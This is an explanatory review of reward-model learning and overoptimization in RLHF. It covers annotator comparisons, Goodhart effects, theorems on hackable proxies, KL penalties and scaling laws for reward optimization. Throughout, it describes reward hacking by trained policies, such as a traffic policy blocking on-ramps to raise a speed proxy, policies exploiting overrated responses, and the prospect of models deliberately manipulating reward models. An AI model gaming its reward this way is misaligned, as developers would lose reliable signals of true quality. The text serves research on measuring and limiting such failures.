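Connectivity is the lowest value that a ratio can take for any two reward models the network could represent. The numerator is the average squared difference between their score gaps on the training pairs, and the denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores on test responses. If connectivity is near zero, two reward models can agree on the training pairs and still rank new responses differently. For a fixed list of items, it is exactly zero when the items fall into two groups that annotators never compared with each other.

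In this bound, wide margins make the order easier to get right, but they also make the gaps harder to estimate because E includes a factor of 1/γ.

The synthetic experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Spacing the items' scores evenly, without changing their order, widened the narrowest gaps and let the network reach a given accuracy with fewer comparisons. This advantage was largest on the closest pairs and shrank as the amount of data grew. Connectivity varied with the quality of the rejected responses. It was about 4 when they were nearly random, but only 0.03 when they were almost always very bad and 0.006 when they were almost always very good. Accuracy was low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

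They then trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using features from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and an existing reward model labeled the pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
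| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With equal amounts of data, accuracy differed by 8 points, so the choice of comparisons matters. The table is weaker evidence that margin and connectivity explain the difference. HH-RLHF has both a wider margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, though that difference is within the noise. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test set. In theory, training and test pairs from the same distribution have a connectivity of 1, but the measured value for UltraFeedback was 0.0009, below SHP's. Connectivity is the lowest ratio over thousands of feature directions, which is probably hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs.

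### Differences that annotators do not see

A near-even split between annotators can mean that two responses are equally good. It can also mean that one is much better in a way that few annotators noticed, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small gap in both cases. Xing separates them with a simple model of limited attention:

log odds of choosing A = b + a · Δ

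Here Δ is the gap a fully informed annotator would see, a is the attention the comparison receives, and b is a default tendency, such as favoring a familiar format.

Suppose the true gap Δ is 2, but a is only 0.05 and b is zero. The log odds are 0.1, so annotators pick the better response 52.5% of the time, exactly as they would with full attention and a gap of 0.1. In both cases, finding the better response takes about 1,100 labels. The Fisher information about Δ is a² · p(1 − p), which is 1/400 of what it would be with full attention and the same even split. If b is −0.3, annotators pick the better response only 45% of the time, and further labels strengthen the wrong conclusion.

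Choice frequencies reveal only the sum b + a · Δ, so more labels collected in the same way can't separate its parts, but other measurements, such as response time, might. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time contained only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, but this was far more than the choice contained.

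Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators judge each pair correctly. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious only next to B. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero. B ranks above A because its easy wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A.

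Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes among 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The votes therefore don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the misfit adds only about 0.001 bits of prediction loss per vote after correcting for noise.

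Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles, so the result does not show that limited attention caused them. The excess was largest for coding prompts, as the theory would suggest, but absent for mathematics, where answers can also be hard to check.

### Why developers still collect comparisons

Christiano and colleagues gave the usual reason for using pairs, which is that people compare items more consistently than they score them. Shah and colleagues had already tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with seven tasks, including judging people's ages from photographs, distances between cities and the relevance of search results. In each task, 100 people either gave numbers or compared items in pairs. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, or the disagreements for tasks with no true answer.

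Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks. They lowered the error rate from 46% to 17% for distances and from 17% to 13% for ages, but only from 31% to 29% for rating advertising taglines. That task is a matter of taste, so it is perhaps the closest to judging a chatbot's answers. Comparing was also faster in every task, though this may be partly because people gave one answer per pair instead of two.

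A rating can still contain more information than a comparison, so comparisons aren't necessarily better just because they are less noisy. Shah and colleagues proved that, under a related model with Gaussian noise, the squared error of both methods is inversely proportional to the number of judgments. Comparisons are therefore better whenever their noise is low enough.

The evidence from language models is less clear. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators who scored Korean responses from 1 to 5 gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, even with a rubric, a reference answer and half an hour of training. This isn't directly comparable to the 72.6% agreement of InstructGPT's contractors, because chance agreement is about 50% with two options and can be as low as 20% with five. In Zhang and colleagues' datasets, agreement on which response was better was higher in HelpSteer2,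 where annotators rated each response separately, than in MultiPref, where they compared responses directly. But the prompts and responses differed, so this is not a fair test either.

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, and measuring the noise in each before choosing between the two methods. This is harder for open-ended responses, which often have no known answer.

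## Why does optimizing a policy find the reward model's errors?

A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors would tend to cancel out in a random sample of responses, but optimization favors responses with high scores, and a disproportionate share of those are overrated. Optimization also moves the policy towards responses unlike the ones developers used to train and test the reward model.

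### Selection favors overrated responses

A response's proxy reward is its true quality plus an error. Suppose that, across the reference policy's responses, quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among responses with a proxy reward of 3, the average error is then 1.5 rather than 0. The average quality is also 1.5, because a high reward is as likely to come from error as from quality.

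The winner then has an average score of about 2.5 in best-of-16 sampling and about 4.6 in best-of-1,000 sampling, and half of each is error. A more accurate reward model lowers error's share. If the standard deviation of the error were half that of quality, error would make up a fifth of the winner's score.

Selection of this kind makes scores too optimistic, but it doesn't make responses worse. The best of 1,000 responses has an average quality of 2.3, compared with 1.25 for the best of 16. The same holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty. The optimal policy under this penalty weights each response by exp(b × proxy), where b is 1/β, so a larger b means harder optimization. If quality and error are independent, the weight splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, and the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. The responses are therefore as good as they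 would be with a perfect reward model and the same b, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is twice as large.

Quality falls as optimization continues only if the reward model's error depends on quality or takes extreme values far more often than it would under a normal distribution.

### An example with three responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which the proxy reward's error depends on the response's true quality. A language model has three possible responses to a prompt, and the proxy reward is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

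| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst response but has the highest score. Because the reference policy rarely gives C, the proxy looks good in testing. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and it would correctly rank 92% of pairs of different responses sampled from the reference policy.

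Gans shows that average quality approaches 0.4 as optimization gets stronger. Weighting the reference probabilities by exp(b × proxy) gives the path to that limit. The last column shows how many pairs of different responses the proxy ranks correctly when they are sampled from the policy at each stage.

| b | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average proxy | Average quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
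| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0% |

At first, the policy mainly replaces B with A, because their scores differ by 0.14, while those of A and C differ by only 0.02. Average quality peaks at 0.86 near b = 30. By then B has almost disappeared, and the only way left to raise the proxy is to replace A with C. When b exceeds about 120, the policy is worse than the reference policy, but the average proxy reward keeps rising.

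Differentiating the weighted average with respect to b gives a simple rule for when optimization helps:

d/db E_b[quality] = Cov_b(quality, proxy)

The subscript means that the average and the covariance are over the responses of the policy at strength b. Quality improves as long as it covaries positively with the proxy among the policy's current responses. The correlation of 0.88 is for the reference policy, so it describes only the start of optimization.

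C's rarity does little to keep the optimized policy from favoring it. C becomes as likely as A when exp(0.02 × b) reaches 0.49 / 0.02, at a b of about 160. If C were a million times rarer but scored 0.2 above A instead of 0.02, it would catch up sooner, at a b of about 85. The b at which an overrated response catches up grows only with the logarithm of its rarity and is inversely proportional to its lead in score.

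### Distribution shift

In the example, the proxy goes from ranking 92% of pairs correctly to ranking none correctly because the policy has moved to other responses, although the proxy's scores never change. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers fit and test a model and the data on which they later use it. The shift is harder to see for a real reward model, because a policy can produce far more texts than any preference dataset contains. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs but still disagreed about new responses.

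*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this shift to define reward hacking. A correlated proxy correlates positively with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the policy in the example is hacking at b = 200 but not at b = 100, although its quality is already past its peak at b = 100.

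They proved a lower bound on what optimization achieves. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy, and let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards there. For any policy that gives only responses the base policy could also give,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 over the policy's responses. Like the KL divergence, it measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, but it grows much faster when the policy favors responses that are very rare under π_ref.

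In the three-response example, the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.056 at b = 10, where the actual gain is 0.081. At b = 100, it guarantees 0.039, and the actual gain is 0.041. At b = 200, it allows a loss of up to 0.201, and the actual loss is 0.188. Between b = 10 and b = 200, the chi-squared divergence rises from 0.4 to 23, while the average proxy reward can never exceed 0.64. The bound holds for every correlated proxy, so it covers typical training as well as the worst case. But to use it, developers need the proxy's correlation with true quality, which they can only estimate.

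Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies in five environments, and the correlation broke down in all of them when they optimized the proxy without a penalty. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The optimized policy made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

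In the RLHF environment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.4 under the base policy to 9.2 after training without a KL penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a well-tuned one. The larger model was an imperfect standard, because the researchers found that enough optimization could hack it too. These results come from actual training runs, but other researchers had used three of the five environments as examples of reward hacking. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how hacking happens than of how often it happens.

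### No imperfect proxy is safe under every change of policy

Other theorems concern the worst case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Moving from one of these policies to the other would then raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward.

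"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. For example, suppose a proxy scores responses A, B and C at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, while their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy ranks all three correctly. A policy that gives A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time gets 0.55 on both the proxy and true quality. A policy that always gives B gets 0.5 on the proxy but 0.6 on true quality. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score but lowers true quality.

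The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because it covers any set of policies that includes all small variations on one of its members. It does not cover finite sets. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward for cleaning two particular rooms is unhackable, since no choice of rooms that scores higher on it has less true value. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover language models either, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can't represent every distribution over responses.

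Even if a harmful change to the policy exists, training may not make it. With the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, exponential weighting shifts probability steadily towards A. Quality never falls, because two rewards that rank the responses in the same order can't have a negative covariance. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their stronger conclusion, that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", follows only if safety means that no change that raises the proxy could do harm.

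### Low average error can hide a large one

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns much less true reward than the best possible policy.

Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every response correctly except one, which has a quality of 0 but a score slightly above 1. If that response has a probability of 0.001 in the training data, the model's average error there is only about 0.001. But a policy that maximizes the score always gives this response, so its regret is as large as possible.

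If every response has a probability of at least d in the data, an average reward model error of ε limits the regret to ε/d, because the errors on the best response and on the one the policy chooses can't add up to more than that. With ten equally common responses and an average error of 0.01, regret is at most 0.1. For free-form text, d is so small that the bound is too large to be useful.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved a similar result for a finite set of outcomes. If no outcome is perfect, unlimited optimization of a proxy that is wrong about only one outcome can still lead to the worst one. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The proxy gives the three safe settings their correct values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but it gives 1 to the setting that makes two trains collide.

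These are worst cases, because the error is placed deliberately. Neither theorem gives the probability that ordinary training produces such an error. That would be unlikely with only four switch settings, but a language model has far more possible responses, and one badly overrated response is enough to cause the failure if training can reach it.

### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. For any target reward, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy then reaches the target within the limit.

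Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy that gives responses scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving responses that score above 100,000 in 0.1% of cases raises the average by about 150 at a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. A light tail prevents such large gains at small divergences. If the probability of a score above t were exp(−t), the first policy would raise the average by about 10 at a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

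If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average quality, so nearly all the extra reward is error. But the theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. A model with a limited response length can produce only a finite number of responses, so its scores are bounded and can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution.

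They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were close to a normal distribution, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The search could not cover every sequence, but on this evidence the heavy-tailed case does not apply to these two reward models.

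Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if error has a light tail and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The light tails therefore don't explain why quality fell when Gao and colleagues optimized against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, as in the three-response example. Policies optimized toward large errors may produce features that people dislike.

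An unbiased reward model can have this problem too. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors. As selection becomes stricter, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses with a quality near 1 need the least error to reach a high score, so they dominate.)

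### Catastrophic outcomes

A policy can have high regret and still be useful. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparisons with the best possible policy can't separate disappointing results from disastrous ones. They also consider the worst possible outcome a poor reference point, though Fluri and colleagues use it, because it represents a malicious agent rather than one with a mistaken goal. They propose comparing an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it.

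In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers calculated how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe under perfect optimization:

information ≥ (1/a) · D(s ‖ v)

Here s is the lowest acceptable expected reward, and v is slightly above the expected reward from optimizing a goal unrelated to what people want. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities s and v. The quantity a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

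If s is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference label contains at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million labels, or nearly 15 million at 0.16 bits each. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

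The proof assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and that the agent then maximizes the proxy perfectly. It also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the rewards of other outcomes and of which outcomes are attainable. This independence is unrealistic for a reward model, which can learn from a few examples that insults are bad and apply this to responses it has never scored.

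Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where a now refers to the most attainable group. They argue that the required information would remain enormous, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment. If outcomes formed a few broad groups that an agent could nearly always reach, a would be close to 1 and the bound would be only a few bits.

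The theorem applies to highly capable agents that pursue a fixed goal in a complex environment, so it does not describe how chatbots are typically trained. Developers usually stop training early and deploy the model with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of such systems to future work. They note that most reported reward hacking has been benign.

When an agent acts over many steps, small errors in the proxy can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in that state instead of going on to the goal. This case is also constructed, and it shows only that a small error can be enough to keep the policy from the goal.

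Marklund and colleagues also proved a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain about the true reward, some proxy within that limit improves on uninformed behavior if optimization is weak enough. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. In the three-response example, quality likewise rises until b is about 30 and later falls below its starting point. The theorem does not give the best strength of optimization for a particular reward model, so developers have to find it by experiment.

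## How far can a policy be optimized before quality falls?

In most experiments, optimizing against a reward model improves responses at first and later makes them worse. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this rise and fall. They found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, but found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

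### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human annotators, and it always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred. They also tried drawing labels at random, so that close pairs sometimes got the "wrong" label, but the results were noisier.

The policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained to imitate human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy with best-of-N sampling and, separately, with PPO. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

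Experimenters generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that they do so because a small proxy cannot accurately model a large gold model, just as a network of limited size cannot capture the complexity of human preferences.

One riddle from the best-of-N runs illustrates both the method and its weakness. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The experiment counts the pothole as an improvement on the sponge because its gold reward was higher.

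### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues expressed gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why the square root is a natural scale. When a policy changes slightly, its expected reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Reward should therefore rise linearly with d early in training, and it roughly did in Anthropic's runs.

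The two optimization methods needed different formulas. In both, α and β are positive constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The lower rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
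| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-N sampling. Gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an N of about 1,400. At 25 nats, the responses would be no better than the starting policy's. Halving β would double the peak reward and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

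Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for N up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because it implies that the gold reward rises infinitely steeply at the start of training. Alternatives without this flaw extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

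The KL values for best-of-N come from the conventional formula, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound. At N = 60,000, the formula probably overestimates the KL for prompts with short answers such as "A sponge".

As optimization increases, quality often rises and then falls, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern "an inevitable property" of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the underlying result more cautiously. Depending on the proxy, quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

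### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues relate α and β to two ways a proxy can fail. In one, which they call regressional Goodhart, optimization selects for independent, normally distributed noise, which slows the rise in quality but doesn't reverse it. They estimate this effect from the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward. The estimate is only approximate, because the proxy reward did not closely follow a straight line and they found no satisfactory formula for it.

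They attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to distribution shift, which they classify as extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment did not separate the two causes.

The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger reward models had a lower β with both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so a larger reward model helped only by slowing the decline. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the highest gold reward attainable with a reward model of a given size.

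Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize sooner. The larger policy started from better responses and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their models could not do.

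### What KL divergence fails to measure

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, and its quality peaked at a higher divergence. Best-of-N stays close to the starting policy because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Each PPO step builds on the previous one, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence has no effect on either reward.

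The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for the other.

The KL penalty did not improve the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it, like stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

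They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training with a well-tuned penalty worked better than training without one. The two results are compatible, because the policy Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty may have been optimized far past the point where its quality peaked.

### More data helped, but not by a clean formula

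Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained almost nothing. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Larger reward models improved faster, but they did not cross the threshold with many fewer comparisons, a result that contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

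Training on new comparisons lowered validation loss more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

But α and β did not follow a simple trend as the dataset grew. Gao and colleagues write that the coefficients' scaling with data is "not as cleanly described" as their scaling with model size. A developer could use these results to estimate the gain from a larger reward model, but not from another 100,000 labels.

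### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues studied the question with a theoretical model in which each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt. A policy then uses the labels to choose a suitable response, subject to a KL divergence of at most K from a reference policy that does not depend on the rewards.

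Let the gain be the expected gold reward of the chosen response minus that of the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues proved that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The number of comparisons and the KL budget both limit the gain, so when one is small, increasing the other can't help much.

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any function f and distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q)

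Let P describe the optimized policy and Q the reference policy, and let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the mean, for any positive t. Since the reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The Anthropic paper had already suggested that the straight line between reward and √KL might be an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) later proved such a bound for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. No training algorithm can exceed this bound, but best-of-N with a perfect reward model comes close. At N = 1,000 and σ = 1, its average gain is 3.24, and the bound is 3.44.

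The new limit comes from M, the number of comparisons. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of those others stays at the mean. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of them.

To bound that best reward, let Z be the amount by which it exceeds the mean, or zero if no compared response is both suitable and above the mean. The exponential of a maximum is never larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2), and hence at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

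gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as the bound from K, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Label noise doesn't affect the argument, because it only makes the labels less informative.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get near the bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking of them. When both K and the amount of data are large, choosing from this ranking achieves a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2, because log √M is half of log M.

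If every response suited the prompt, a knockout tournament could close even that gap by finding the best of M + 1 responses with M noise-free comparisons. But the theorem excludes such tournaments because they use earlier labels to choose which responses to compare.

### What another hundredfold of data would buy

If p is 1 and data are the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 multiplies the bound by about

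√(log 300,000 / log 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.25

Increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the optimization limit by about a quarter. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add 17%. Doubling the limit at 3,000 comparisons would take about 80 trillion comparisons.

The figure depends on p, which nobody has measured. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the exact bound rises by about 45% between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons, because 3,000 comparisons would then include only about 60 suitable responses.

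### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, and the researchers divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which the average gold reward was highest.

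They also tried reweighting the 8,192 responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Neither method trains a policy, so the tests leave out some behavior that PPO might produce, such as favoring responses that would almost never appear among 8,192 samples.

Aouad and colleagues fitted four straight lines to each set of ten peak rewards, one as a function of √log M and the others as functions of three alternatives. The table gives the share of variance each line explained in four of the ten settings.

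| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noise-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not significant with either kind of label, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve in √log M departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its total rise. Both imply strongly diminishing returns over that range.

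Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore shows the value of adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. The curve might look different if the same number of comparisons were spread over more prompts.

The experiment also departs from the theory. In the proof, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. In the experiment, none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so all of the measured gain came from the reward models generalizing to new prompts and responses. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of such generalization. They also found that gold rewards for individual prompts were not normally distributed. The fit was good despite these differences, which suggests that slow growth doesn't depend on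 the exact assumptions, but also means that the proof doesn't fully explain the fit.

### Choosing a KL budget from the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to M. With 3,000 comparisons, N should be about 8,200 if p is 1, but only about 80 if p is 0.01.

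A developer could avoid estimating p by using human evaluations to find the best budget for one dataset, then adding log 10, or 2.3 nats, for every tenfold increase in comparisons. This increment is also uncertain, because the policy that Aouad and colleagues constructed for their lower bound can use only about half as much, 1.15 nats per tenfold increase. Their experiments measured the peak's height for each M but did not test whether it occurred at the recommended K.

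The theorem doesn't predict a decline beyond this budget either. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the labels, and maximizing it more strongly never lowers expected quality, though the gain levels off. Real reward models are worse than this ideal, and Gao and colleagues' β measures how quickly quality falls as a result. A complete rule would have to predict β from the amount of data, which neither study does.

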